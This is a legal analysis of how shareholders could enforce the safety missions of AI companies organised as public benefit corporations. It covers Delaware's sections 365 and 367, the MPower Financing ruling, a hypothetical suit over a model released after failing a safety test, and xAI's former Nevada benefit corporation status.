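OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so its shareholders still need to hold 2% of them to sue. The OpenAI Foundation could meet that threshold easily, but it controls the company and has little need to sue. An OpenAI employee who thinks the board is neglecting safety has no realistic way to reach 2%.

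### Employees, small funds and pooled holdings

Many of the people who care most about Anthropic's mission work there, and some of them may own $2 million of its stock. Employees are also more likely than outside investors to know when the board has ignored a warning. Anthropic issues employees separate shares for voting on certain matters, but these shares have no economic rights, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so they probably don't count towards the $2 million.

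Employees who sell stock can lose their standing to sue. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee who started with 22,000 shares and sold a tenth would have gone from about $2.1 million of stock to $1.9 million, and would have needed another plaintiff to reach the $2 million required to sue. Employees also have a reason not to sue the people who run the company they work for.

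The threshold is low for an investment fund. A fund that manages $100 million and keeps 2% of it, or $2 million, in Anthropic can sue alone. Twenty people with $100,000 of stock each could sue together, as could 400 people with $5,000 each. Anthropic raised more than $81.3 billion in its offering. If retail investors bought the full 20% set aside for them, they paid about $16 billion, thousands of times what a group would need. At SpaceX, a group would need about $53 billion of stock. Even at Anthropic, someone forming a group would have to find other shareholders and persuade them to join the suit.

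The listing also gives outsiders a way around section 365(b). A foundation or safety charity that has no right to sue as a beneficiary of the mission can buy $2 million of Anthropic stock and sue as a shareholder. It can sell the stock later, though the price may fall. To bring a derivative suit, it must buy the stock before the board's wrongdoing occurs.

Shareholders of a PBC's parent company are in a weaker position than the PBC's direct shareholders. If Alphabet put an AI laboratory into a wholly owned PBC, Alphabet would be the only shareholder, and it would be unlikely to sue a board it had chosen. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo think that Alphabet's own shareholders might be able to bring a "double derivative" suit, in which shareholders of a parent enforce a claim that belongs to its subsidiary, but that Delaware case law may make this largely impracticable.

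### What a court could order

If the directors had no conflict of interest, the plaintiffs will probably have to seek an injunction, because damages are unlikely to be available. Under section 365(c), these directors' failure to balance the required interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith, so an exculpation clause in the charter protects them from damages. Owning the company's stock doesn't create a conflict by itself.

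Under section 365(c), a director's unconflicted failure to balance is not a breach of loyalty "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". The founders could write a charter that makes it one. Directors would then risk their own money if they neglected the mission. That would be one of the strongest commitments a PBC could make, though it would probably make directors harder to recruit.

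The protection from damages also makes derivative suits harder to bring. If the directors can't owe damages for a failure to balance, the plaintiffs will struggle to show that asking the board to sue would be futile. They would do better to bring a direct suit, but they would then have to persuade the court that the failure had wronged them and not just the company.

In the model release example, if a court found that the board had ignored its mission, it could declare that the directors had broken their duty and block the release until they had considered the mission properly. The court would be much less likely to decide how many months of testing were enough. The board could read the safety team's request, record its reasons and approve the release again the following week, and its new decision would have the full protection of section 365(b).

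Even a short delay might be valuable if it gave the safety team time to find a serious flaw. But the plaintiffs would have to reach court before the release. To get an order before trial, they would need to show that they would probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. Shareholders often learn of a release when the public does. If people have already downloaded the model by then, an injunction cannot bring back their copies.

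### Who would pay the lawyers

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers. When a shareholder suit succeeds, however, the court can award the plaintiffs' lawyers a share of the money they recover for the company, so law firms can take these cases without charging the client. A court can award a large fee from a sum like the $190 million Facebook settlement.

A suit that ends in an injunction produces no money from which to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers, but Delaware courts can order the company to pay them if the suit brought a substantial benefit to the company or its shareholders. In a suit over a mission, much of the benefit would go to other people. The lawyers could argue that a public benefit corporation benefits whenever its directors obey its charter, but that argument is untested, and they would risk not being paid.

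The plaintiffs have little financial reason to pay for the case themselves. A $2 million stake is about one part in 650,000 of a company worth $1.3 trillion, so even if a lawsuit made Anthropic $1 billion richer, the plaintiffs' share of the gain would be about $1,500. Litigation through trial can cost millions. The directors may pay nothing, because under Section 365(c) a failure to balance does not count as bad faith for the rules that let a company cover its directors' legal expenses.

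Delaware bars company bylaws that make a losing shareholder pay the company's legal bill, which limits the financial risk of suing. But a suit over a mission still needs a plaintiff willing to lose money on it, such as a foundation, a wealthy former employee or an advocacy group with donors.

### Whether shareholders are the right enforcers

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, and Frederick Alexander, a lawyer who worked on the PBC statute, have defended a design in which directors answer to shareholders alone. The usual argument for it is that directors who answer to everyone can excuse any decision by pointing to someone it helped. Shareholders elect the board and have money at stake, so they have the power and a reason to watch it. If everyone with an interest in the mission could sue, anyone could sue Anthropic over a product launch, and competitors might do so just to slow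 it down.

Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo make a similar case in more technical terms. They write that the drafters took care not to create new kinds of legal interest and relied on shareholders' suits to keep PBCs accountable. The ownership threshold limits those suits to people with an appreciable stake, but $2 million is not an appreciable share of Anthropic. The threshold excludes people with a few hundred shares, but an advocacy group with a rich donor could meet it.

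Yosifon thinks the statute mainly gives directors more power. Directors of an ordinary corporation choose how to pursue profit but can't choose a different goal, while PBC directors also decide how much weight to give profit. Outsiders can't sue them over that balance, shareholders need a minimum stake to do so, and section 365(c) removes some of the claims that ordinary directors fear most. Yosifon reads that section as protecting directors who have no conflict of interest even from oversight claims, as long as the oversight concerns balancing. That would weaken the kind of claim that forced Meta's directors to settle, though a board that knowingly let the company break the law could hardly defend itself by saying it was balancing.

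Yosifon therefore expects PBCs to take bold risks. His example is an AI company whose stated benefit is environmental protection. Its directors decide that AI will eventually help the environment so much that the company should build it quickly, even if generating the electricity to train it devastates the local environment. Shareholders of an ordinary corporation might at least delay or embarrass a board that acted so hastily, but Yosifon thinks a PBC's shareholders could not. Directors of a company whose mission is safe AI might similarly accept a dangerous release now because they believed it would keep less careful rivals from winning.

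The same freedom can protect a mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. He said the price was so high that the directors' duties would have required them to sell even if they had distrusted Musk as an owner. PBC directors could have weighed their distrust against the price. They could also weigh a high bid for an AI company against the bidder's plan to raise profits by abandoning the company's safety commitments.

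Yosifon supports his view with the lack of litigation. When he wrote in 2025, the country had thousands of PBCs, but no published opinion had interpreted their directors' duties. He attributes this to the protections in the statute, but there are other likely reasons. At a private company, the shareholders with 2% tend to be founders and investment funds, who can usually settle a disagreement without suing. Few PBCs are listed, and Ortutay's examples, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic and don't build anything that many people fear. Yosifon's comparison with ordinary corporations is also a little unfair, because a Meta shareholder can bring a derivative suit with one share but has no mission to enforce.

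He is more convincing when he says that the balancing requirement doesn't favour any particular idea of the public good. It doesn't favour safety-minded plaintiffs either. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's list of possible claims includes the claim that directors have stopped pursuing a return for shareholders. Investors who want higher profits can therefore use section 367 against a board that is too cautious, and they have more money to gain from suing than safety-minded plaintiffs do. According to Simmerman and colleagues, the plaintiffs in the July 2026 case complained mainly about their own financial interests.

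A company can also give up PBC status through an ordinary charter amendment. Yosifon points out that only shareholders could sue to stop directors from dropping the mission this way.

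## The MPower Financing case: how a court reviews directors' balancing

For years, lawyers had little beyond the text of section 365 to help them predict how a court would review decisions by the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). The first written decision on those directors' duties came from a dispute at MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC that lends to international students. On July 29, 2026, the court dismissed the case, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, before trial (Cook, 2026). The plaintiffs were shareholders who had lost most of their stake in a rescue deal, and they were not trying to protect the company's mission, but a shareholder who sued a PBC's board over AI safety would face the same defences.

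### A rescue that changed who owned the company

MPower had lent more than $600 million to students since its founding. Its own loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025. In October 2024 it hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the effort failed.

Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered to fill the gap. MPower already owed them nearly $109 million, and they owned 25.5% of its common stock. Tilden Park had also chosen two of the nine directors. The funds first offered $15 million. On January 30, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and asked for the right to convert their debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price later raised to $2.25. MPower's last financing round, in 2021, had valued a share at $15.50. If the funds converted their debt, they would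 own nearly 85% of the company, and everyone else's combined stake would fall from 74.5% to about 15%.

The board approved the outline the next day, with Tilden Park's two directors abstaining, but kept the right to look for other offers. It then gave the decision to a special committee of three directors who had no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for the same amount of money on terms that would cost the other shareholders less. Outside investors had from March 6 to March 15 to make offers.

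According to the shareholders' complaint, the committee approved the funds' deal on March 28 without the shareholder vote that one of the company's lawyers had recommended and the chief executive had supported. Holders of more than half the stock had written to the board to object and to ask for a vote. A group of existing shareholders had offered to raise $20 million themselves, but the adviser turned them away. The final agreements provided for a loan of about $28 million and gave the funds the right to appoint seven directors and a veto over new shares, new debt, mergers and the hiring and firing of managers.

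Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued in August 2025. They alleged that the committee had not tried hard enough to find a better deal, and that the two funds had helped it breach its duties.

### The best price is not the only goal

The plaintiffs relied on the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision about the sale of the cosmetics company. When the directors of an ordinary corporation sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available for the shareholders. Courts review such sales under "enhanced scrutiny", in which a judge asks whether the directors had a reasonable goal and took reasonable steps to reach it. This test is stricter than the business judgment rule but easier on directors than entire fairness. Courts apply it because even directors with no obvious conflict may have mixed motives when control of their company is being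 sold.

Nobody in the MPower case seemed to dispute that the rescue would have triggered *Revlon* at an ordinary corporation. To decide what difference PBC status made, Cook separated what directors must do from how a court reviews what they did. Section 365(a) tells PBC directors to balance price against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They therefore have no duty to pursue the best price above all else, because a judge cannot require them to balance three interests and also put one first.

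This helps a PBC's board that wants to protect a mission, because the board can consider which bidder would be the most responsible owner. A board bound by *Revlon* can't do that, as explained in a 2014 article by Leo Strine, the former chief justice, which Cook quotes. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, some lawyers call the PBC form a "sweet pill" because it lets directors turn down a high bidder who doesn't support the mission without the harsh measures of a poison pill. However, the decision doesn't require them to turn that bidder down. Morrison Foerster also notes that Cook did not rely on the *Revlon* conclusion to dismiss the case, so later judges may not feel bound by it.

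Cook left open whether courts should still apply enhanced scrutiny when a PBC changes hands. A sale of control has enormous consequences whatever form the company takes, so a judge might ask whether the directors' balancing "fell outside the range of reasonableness". Cook called this possible test "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. In *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute*, Alexander, Hamermesh and colleagues (2014) had suggested a different test, under which a court might check whether the directors had obtained a reasonable total value from the sale, but defer to them on how to divide it between shareholders and the public.

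Cook's version is better for a safety-minded shareholder because it would let a judge review the balance itself. The shareholder could then argue that the board had given the mission unreasonably little weight. Under the 2014 proposal, the judge would look closely only at the total value. But either test would apply to a sale of control, not to everyday decisions such as when to release a model.

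### The safe harbor, condition by condition

Cook dismissed the case under section 365(b), a safe harbor for directors' balancing decisions. It treats directors as having fulfilled their fiduciary duties if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the outcome and did not choose something that everyone of "ordinary, sound judgment" would reject. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe the section as in effect a business judgment rule written into the statute. The burden is on the plaintiffs to allege facts suggesting that the directors failed to meet at least one of the conditions.

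The plaintiffs conceded that the three committee members were disinterested and independent, which satisfied one condition of the safe harbor. At a larger company, a plaintiff would examine this condition most closely, because the safe harbor does not protect a director who has a personal stake in the outcome.

The statute doesn't define "informed". Under the business judgment rule, a director is informed enough unless they were grossly negligent, which in Delaware means something close to reckless. Under enhanced scrutiny, the plaintiff would only have to show that the director's efforts to learn the facts were unreasonable. Cook did not choose between the two standards, because the plaintiffs failed both. They admitted they had no evidence of gross negligence. In their complaint, they criticised only the search for a better deal, which concerned the shareholders' financial interests, and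 did not address whether the committee had informed itself about the students or the mission.

Cook's wording could cause trouble for safety-minded plaintiffs. He wrote that even under the more demanding standard, a plaintiff must allege that directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests". Several law firms take this to mean that the plaintiff must allege a failure on all three, and Morrison Foerster thinks it suggests that directors could defend themselves by showing that they had considered any one of them. On that reading, a board that studied its revenue forecasts but never asked about safety would count as informed.

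That reading is hard to reconcile with section 365(a), since directors can hardly balance an interest they know nothing about. The complaint before Cook also discussed only money, so Cook did not have to decide how to treat one that discussed only the mission. A later judge could reasonably limit the passage to plaintiffs who ignore the mission. Until one does, a careful plaintiff would challenge the board's preparation on every interest for which there is any evidence.

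The remaining condition is that some sensible person would approve the decision. Cook equated a decision that fails this test with "waste", an old corporate law term for giving away the company's assets. A deal is waste only if the company receives literally nothing for what it gives. MPower received cash that it urgently needed, so the rescue was plainly not waste.

The waste test suits a financing deal better than a decision about safety. It measures what the company gets in return, and almost any AI model with paying customers brings in something, so a judge who applied it this way would never consider the harm a release might do to other people. A plaintiff could argue that section 365(b) refers to sound judgment, and that the soundness of a PBC's decision depends on all three interests it affects. Cook had no reason to consider that argument, because the plaintiffs did not try to show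 waste.

### The evidence nobody asked for

In a later brief, the plaintiffs did argue that the committee had not balanced anything. Cook rejected this because they had not said it in their complaint and had no facts to support it. They pointed out that the record contained no sign of balancing, but it was their job to supply the supporting facts, and they had never used their right to inspect MPower's books and records. Cook mentioned this twice. He dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claims again.

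According to the law firm Cooley, MPower won because the plaintiffs never properly alleged a failure to balance, not because the record showed that the committee had balanced. Nobody outside the company knows whether the three directors considered the needs of international students. Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, warn against reading too much into a case with so many concessions and think a better complaint could be much harder to dismiss.

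Future plaintiffs will probably inspect the records first, and boards are preparing for this. Cooley, Morrison Foerster and Wachtell Lipton (2026) all advise PBC directors to create a record showing that they considered the relevant interests. A board that takes this advice may discuss its mission more carefully, or its lawyers may just add a paragraph to the minutes. Glover and Korn say that the quality of the discussion will matter more than formally mentioning each interest, but a plaintiff will struggle to prove that a well-drafted paragraph was insincere.

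### A suit about money

According to Morrison Foerster, the complaint used the words "public benefit" once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. The plaintiffs had good reason to leave out the mission, because it probably favoured the defendants. The shareholders lost out in the rescue, but it gave MPower cash to stay in business, and students could not borrow from a company that had collapsed.

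The first court to apply the safe harbor used it to protect directors from investors who wanted a better deal, which is the kind of protection supporters of the PBC form had hoped for. But section 365(b) applies equally to plaintiffs who want more profit and those who want more safety, so the precedent will be just as useful to a board that neglects its mission.

Cook never mentions section 367, which sets the ownership threshold. The plaintiffs held about fifteen times the 2% that a private PBC's shareholders need, so nobody had a reason to raise it. The decision therefore doesn't settle which lawsuits count as suits to enforce the balancing requirement. Cook also doesn't discuss whether the claim belonged to the shareholders or to the company.

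### Stock ownership, good faith and the charter

Directors who own stock usually gain when the company puts profit ahead of its mission. Without section 365(c), a plaintiff could accuse nearly every director of a conflict of interest in nearly every decision. But the section doesn't protect a director whose stock would create a conflict at an ordinary corporation, for example because the director owns a special class of shares entitled to most of the money from a sale of the company.

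Cook thought a plaintiff could conceivably show bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests. But the good-faith rule in section 365(c) would still protect directors with no conflict of interest from damages, apparently even if they had ignored the mission completely.

The statute doesn't specify whose conflict matters. If only the people who made the decision count, a board with several conflicted members can keep the protection by handing the decision to a committee with no conflicted members, as MPower did. If the whole board counts, the other directors might lose their protection even if a conflicted director stayed out of the vote. Cook raised the question in a footnote but did not answer it, because the defendants had not relied on section 365(c). Cook did add that being chosen by a party to a deal doesn't by itself give a director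 a conflict.

A company can remove this protection in its charter, which is unusual. A corporation can change its directors' fiduciary duties only where a statute allows it, according to *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide to Delaware law.

A charter clause that did so would have limited effect, because the words in the Delaware Code that allow for it appear in section 365(c) but not in section 365(b). A director who made an informed, disinterested and minimally sensible decision would presumably still have fulfilled their duties under section 365(b), so the court would never reach the question of damages. The clause would matter only if a plaintiff first showed that the decision fell outside that safe harbor.

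Section 365(b) also protects people outside the board. The claim against the two funds failed because the law treats the directors as having committed no breach, so the funds could not have aided one. An exculpation clause doesn't protect outsiders in this way, since it only limits what directors pay. If a large investor pressed an AI company's board to release a model early, and the board's decision met the conditions of section 365(b), a shareholder could not sue the investor for aiding a breach of duty. Glover and Korn point out that a controlling shareholder may still owe its own duties, an issue Cook did not consider.

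### A hypothetical suit over a failed safety test

In this invented case, a Delaware PBC with shares on Nasdaq has promised in its charter to develop advanced AI safely. It has also published a policy of not releasing any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Its newest model does this in the company's own test. The safety team reports the result to the nine directors, and the chief executive tells them that a competitor will launch a similar model within weeks. After an hour's discussion, they vote seven to two to release the model with extra monitoring. No law forbids the release. The charter has an ordinary exculpation clause and doesn't alter the good-faith rule in section 365(c).

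The day after the release, an investment fund with $3 million of the stock reads about the failed test and decides to sue. It owns enough to do so, because a shareholder in a listed company needs only $2 million of stock. It should then ask for the minutes and board papers, since failing to request them hurt the MPower plaintiffs' case. The failed test and the published policy give the fund a reasonable basis for the request, though the company may resist.

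To sue on the company's behalf, the fund would have to ask the board to bring the case or show that at least five of the nine directors could not consider the request impartially. Voting for the release doesn't by itself show that the seven directors who did so are partial. They gained nothing from it except as shareholders, and the exculpation clause and section 365(c) protect them from damages. A derivative suit would probably fail at this stage.

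The fund could instead argue that the board wronged the shareholders directly, though no court has settled whether such a claim is available. The statute gives the argument some support, since section 365(b) refers to duties to "stockholders and the corporation" and section 367 covers "individual" suits as well as derivative ones. The company would reply that section 367 sets a minimum shareholding and creates no new claims, and that a dangerous model harms the public or the company before it harms any shareholder.

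If the judge accepts the direct suit, the complaint must allege facts that take the decision outside section 365(b), and the board papers make this very difficult. The directors read the report of the failed test, so they were informed, and they had no personal stake. The company will earn money from the model, so the release isn't waste. A product release is not a sale of control, so the fund has no good argument for enhanced scrutiny. The suit probably fails here, even though everyone agrees that the model failed the test.

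The published policy wouldn't change the result. A board can normally depart from its own policy, and an hour's discussion of whether to do so looks like the balancing the statute requires.

Even if the fund got past the safe harbor, it would have little to win. It could not recover damages from the directors, but it could ask for an order to withdraw the model until the board had reconsidered. Withdrawal would be possible if the model ran only on the company's own servers. Delay would be a serious problem. The MPower plaintiffs asked for an injunction and a fast timetable, but the court refused the timetable and they later dropped the request for an injunction. Almost a year passed between their complaint and the ruling, and an AI company might replace a model twice in that time.

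Different facts could save the suit:

- The directors never saw the test result. If they knew that the policy required a test and approved the release without asking how it had gone, a judge might find gross negligence. The directors would lose the safe harbor, although they would still owe no damages. If the chief executive had hidden the result from them, the fund would have a better case against the chief executive, whom section 365(b) doesn't protect as an officer.
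- Five directors owned large stakes in a supplier that would receive a bonus if the model launched that month. This would help at almost every stage. The five would not be disinterested, section 365(c) would no longer protect their good faith, and the fund would not have to ask the board to sue.
- The minutes recorded a discussion of revenue and nothing else. The fund could then allege that the board had not balanced at all, which the MPower plaintiffs said too late and without evidence. It would still have to overcome Cook's remark about the three interests.
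- The charter itself prohibited the release of any model that failed a named test.

The last of these would probably make the strongest case for a plaintiff who cares about safety and has no evidence of a conflict. Section 365(b) covers only decisions that involve balancing, and a flat prohibition in the charter leaves the directors nothing to balance. The judge would have to read the clause and the test result, but not decide whether the release was wise. For the same reason, the suit might not need to meet the ownership threshold, which applies only to claims about balancing. No court has ruled on such a clause. Few boards would welcome one, because it would also stop them from releasing a model when the test was faulty.

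## xAI in Nevada: benefit corporations outside Delaware

Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) statute is unusual. Between 30 and 40 states offer some kind of benefit corporation, according to Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* Most of them follow a model law that provides a special lawsuit for enforcing a company's social purpose. B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social performance, introduced the model in 2010, according to Chang (2024), in *Substance over Symbolism*. Nevada passed its version in 2013, and Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, was later a Nevada benefit corporation for about a year.

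Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. Its stated purpose, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, was to have an overall "material positive impact on society and the environment". By May 9, 2024, the company had quietly given up its benefit corporation status, a change that CNBC reported from Nevada records only in August 2025. Three months before that report, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI with Anthropic among the AI companies that had become public benefit corporations.

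### A purpose that would fit any company

xAI's stated purpose repeats Nevada's definition of a "general public benefit". Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, every benefit corporation in the state has that purpose automatically. A company may add a specific public benefit of its own, as Anthropic did in Delaware when it promised to develop AI responsibly. The purpose that The Decoder quoted doesn't mention AI and would have suited a bakery equally well.

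Nevada law would have let Musk make a much firmer promise. Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation don't have to put any one interest first unless the company has stated its intention to give priority to a specific public benefit named in its charter. xAI's charter could therefore have ranked the safe development of AI above profit. Delaware's balancing section has no equivalent exception.

The law requires only that the company assess itself against a standard written by an independent organisation, and nobody has to audit the result. The Decoder also reported, incorrectly, that an outsider would have to assess xAI's performance every year.

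These standards were not designed for AI. Nevada requires them to cover a company's effects on its workers, customers, community and environment. B Lab's certification meets the legal criteria, according to Joo. In 2024 a company needed 80 of 200 possible points to earn it, with no minimum in any category. An AI company with generous employment policies and clean electricity might have reached 80 points without testing its models for dangerous abilities.

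### The benefit enforcement proceeding

Under the model law, a benefit enforcement proceeding is the only way to sue a benefit corporation or its directors for neglecting the public benefit. Nevada allows one for any of these breaches:

- The company fails to pursue its general public benefit, or a specific benefit in its charter.
- A director or officer violates a duty that the benefit corporation chapter imposes.
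- The company fails to send shareholders its annual benefit report or to post the report on its website.

The company can bring the proceeding itself, though a board will rarely have its company sue over the board's own conduct. Anyone else must sue derivatively, on the company's behalf. The model section that Prince reproduces in *B Lab Statutory Model* gives that right to holders of at least 2% of a class or series of shares and to owners of at least 5% of a parent company. Nevada and California also give it to any director and to anyone named in the company's charter or bylaws.

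The right to name an enforcer is the most useful of these for a mission. A founder could give it to a safety research institute or a committee of employees, neither of which would need to own stock. In Delaware, only stockholders can sue over the directors' balancing. A dissenting director's right to sue is also valuable, because directors already have the board papers that a shareholder would have to fight to get. This right would have been of little use at xAI in its first months, when Nevada filings listed Musk as the only director.

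Among other differences from Delaware, Nevada lets shareholders sue if they hold at least 2% of a class or series, which can be far less than 2% of the company. Suppose an AI company worth $50 billion had raised $500 million by selling a separate series of preferred stock. An investor with $10 million of that series could sue, whereas a 2% stake in the whole company would cost $1 billion.

Shareholders of a Nevada company may not be able to pool their stock to qualify to sue. The model law gives the right to "a person or group of persons" with 2% of the shares, but Nevada's statute refers to "a shareholder". Nevada uses the longer phrase for owners of a parent company, so a court could conclude that the legislature left it out here on purpose.

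Nevada also measures the 2% at the time of the breach, while Delaware measures its threshold on the day the plaintiffs file. So in Nevada, an advocacy group can't read about a reckless decision, buy stock and sue over it. But an employee who held 2% at the time of the decision would still meet the threshold after selling some shares.

California doesn't require shareholders to hold a minimum stake to sue to enforce a benefit corporation's mission (Public.law, *Corporations Code section 14623*). The same section's rule on costs matches Nevada's (FindLaw, *California Code, Corporations Code*).

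| | Nevada | California |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders who may sue | Holders of at least 2% of a class or series at the time of the breach | Any shareholder |
| Directors | Any director | Any director |
| Owners of a parent company | Holders of at least 5% at the time of the breach | Holders of at least 5% |
| Other people | Anyone named in the charter or bylaws | Anyone named in the charter or bylaws |
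| Damages from the company for failing to create the benefit | None | None |
| Plaintiff's legal costs | Court may award them if the breach had no justification | Court may award them if the breach had no justification |

If xAI had kept its benefit corporation status, Nevada law would have explicitly allowed anyone with 5% of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to sue. In Delaware, it is unclear whether shareholders of a PBC's parent company can do so. At the price in SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus, 5% was worth about $88 billion, so hardly anyone except Musk could have used the Nevada rule.

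### What a plaintiff could win

Under Nevada law, neither a benefit corporation nor its directors can be made to pay damages for the company's failure to create a public benefit. Joo explains that the model law lets a charter make directors liable, but Nevada forbids charter clauses inconsistent with its benefit corporation chapter, so such a clause would probably be invalid there. A court could presumably still order the company to publish a missing report or the board to reconsider a decision.

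The rule on costs helps a plaintiff who can't expect any money from the case, but only partly, because the court doesn't have to award costs and the plaintiff must pay the lawyers until the case ends.

As in Delaware, the ban on damages makes it hard to show that asking the board to sue would be futile. A Delaware shareholder might avoid this problem by bringing a direct suit, but in Nevada shareholders can bring a benefit enforcement proceeding only derivatively.

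The plaintiff also needs a breach that a court will recognise. Suppose xAI's board had released a model in early 2024 without the extra tests its safety team wanted. Nevada law required the directors to consider the effects on shareholders, workers, customers, society, the environment, the company's long-term interests and its ability to achieve its public benefit, but not to act on any of them. Nevada's business judgment rule also protected the directors, so a board that read the safety team's request and discussed it would almost certainly have met its legal duty.

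A shareholder could instead have claimed that the company failed to pursue its general public benefit. That claim doesn't depend on what any director knew or considered. But the test is the company's impact on society and the environment "taken as a whole", so xAI could have argued that its chatbot's usefulness outweighed the risks of one release. Under Nevada's definition, a breach also depends only on whether the company pursued the benefit, not on how well it did so.

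The annual report is the easiest duty to enforce because a judge only has to determine whether the company posted it. The report must include the board's opinion on whether the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public benefit and, if so, how. Directors will seldom admit to failure, but a false denial would at least be on a public website. Delaware PBCs have to report only every two years and can send the statement to shareholders alone.

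Nevada gives benefit corporations 120 days after the end of their financial year to deliver the report. If xAI's year ended in December, its first report was due by April 29, 2024. By May 9, xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. The timing may be a coincidence, but the change meant that xAI didn't have to publish any later reports.

### The vote to leave

Under the model law, a company can give up benefit corporation status only with a "minimum status vote". Every class and series of shares votes separately, including shares that normally carry no vote, and at least two-thirds of the votes in each must favour the change. Nevada follows this rule and requires the same vote for a merger that would end the company's status and for a sale of nearly all its assets outside the ordinary course of business.

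Delaware is now much more lenient about letting a public benefit corporation (PBC) give up that status. Until 2020, doing so required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding stock entitled to vote. The legislature then repealed that requirement, so an ordinary charter amendment, approved by a simple majority, is now enough unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. Law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon wrote that this freedom to abandon the form "raises the question" of what value the PBC statute provides.

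Some states also let shareholders who oppose the change sell their shares back to the company. In California the company must pay fair market value, according to Public.law's *Corporations Code section 14604*, and the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes lists a similar right. Buyouts make it more expensive to abandon the mission if many shareholders object, though the company can still do so.

Nevada's benefit corporation chapter entitles shareholders to a buyout at market value only if they object when the company becomes a benefit corporation. Shareholders who invested because of the social purpose have no such right when the company drops it. Delaware also offers no buyout when a public benefit corporation gives up that status by amending its charter.

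### Whether a minority could have stopped xAI

On paper, a safety-minded minority at xAI had a stronger position than one at Meta or SpaceX, where Mark Zuckerberg and Musk, respectively, can outvote everyone else. Even if Musk had held most of xAI's shares, he could not have used them to outvote another class. Holders of slightly more than a third of any class or series could have blocked the change by voting against it or not voting.

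In late 2023 xAI disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion. If it had sold $1 billion of stock as a separate series before the vote to give up its benefit corporation status, investors holding about $334 million of that series could have kept xAI a benefit corporation. Investors in a smaller series would have needed less stock. Employees could have done the same if they held a class of their own.

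xAI was private and did not publish how its shares were divided, so outsiders can't tell whether any investor had a veto. If the company followed the law, at least two-thirds of every class agreed to the change. The safeguard works only if enough of some class belongs to people who value the mission, and most of those who invest in a fast-growing AI company presumably want a return.

If xAI did not get the necessary votes, the amendment had no legal effect, and a shareholder could ask a court to declare this. The company could argue that the 2% threshold applies, because a defective vote violates an obligation under the benefit corporation chapter and so can be challenged only in a benefit enforcement proceeding. The shareholder could reply that the suit concerns their own right to vote. The shareholder's argument seems better, because every shareholder has that right, and it would mean little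 if only large holders could defend it.

Giving up benefit corporation status early also made later deals easier. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation when it became part of SpaceX in February 2026, two-thirds of every class of shareholders would have had to approve a merger that ended that status.

### A lawsuit with no known cases

No court is known to have decided a benefit enforcement proceeding. Dorff (2025) noted in *A Strong First Step* "the complete absence of any reported judicial opinions" on the governance of benefit corporations or PBCs. The MPower decision ended that absence in July 2026, but it applied Delaware's statute, which doesn't provide for these proceedings. Someone may have filed one and then settled or dropped it, which would leave no published opinion.

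The lack of cases doesn't mean that companies have kept their promises. According to Dorff, most benefit corporations don't publish the reports the law requires, and most states don't enforce the requirement. Even where a breach is easy to prove, few people have both the right to sue and a reason to pay for a lawsuit.

Joo's example is Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, which became a California benefit corporation in 2012. In its charter, Patagonia promises a "Just, Equitable and Supportive Working Environment". In June 2024 it gave 90 customer service workers 72 hours to choose between moving to another city and resigning with severance pay. The workers had no right to bring a benefit enforcement proceeding, and Joo thinks the promise is too vague for even a shareholder to prove a violation.

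Patagonia has also promised to give 1% of its annual net revenue to environmental groups, a commitment that a court could easily check. It adopted that policy in 1985, before benefit corporations existed. Since 2022, a nonprofit has owned all of its non-voting stock, and a trust controlled by the founding family has owned all of its voting stock. According to Joo, only those two owners and the board that the trust elects can enforce the promise, so nobody else could sue if they agreed to abandon it.

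### Dorff and Joo on what the form is good for

Michael Dorff, the law professor whose reading of PBCs' securities filings Yosifon cites, mainly argues in *Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation* (2024) that these laws are excellent at strengthening a company's existing commitment to its social purpose, though poor at enforcing that purpose. He doesn't see lawsuits as their main value. A board that sincerely wants to do good will use the required balancing to think about the costs of each decision, and the report to review the past year. The company's legal status also attracts employees, investors and customers who share its purpose and will complain if it strays.

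Joo agrees with the argument but draws a gloomier conclusion. If the benefit corporation form helps only companies that already want to behave well, it does nothing about the others. Joo also doubts that well-meaning companies need it, because ordinary corporate law already lets directors spend generously on other people. In a 1991 Delaware case, for example, the business judgment rule protected Occidental Petroleum's plan to spend $50 million on a museum for its chief executive's art collection. Joo thinks the Craigslist decision punished the company's directors mainly for saying openly that they didn't care about making money.

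On this view, companies neglect the public because of financial incentives, not legal duties. High share prices bring executives higher pay and protect them from takeovers. Joo points to Emmanuel Faber, who ran the food company Danone and tried to obtain B Lab's certification for all of its sales. Activist shareholders rebelled against his sustainability agenda, and the board removed him. Joo fears that benefit corporation laws create a false impression of reform and, like the judge in the Meta case, would prefer laws that regulate harmful conduct directly.

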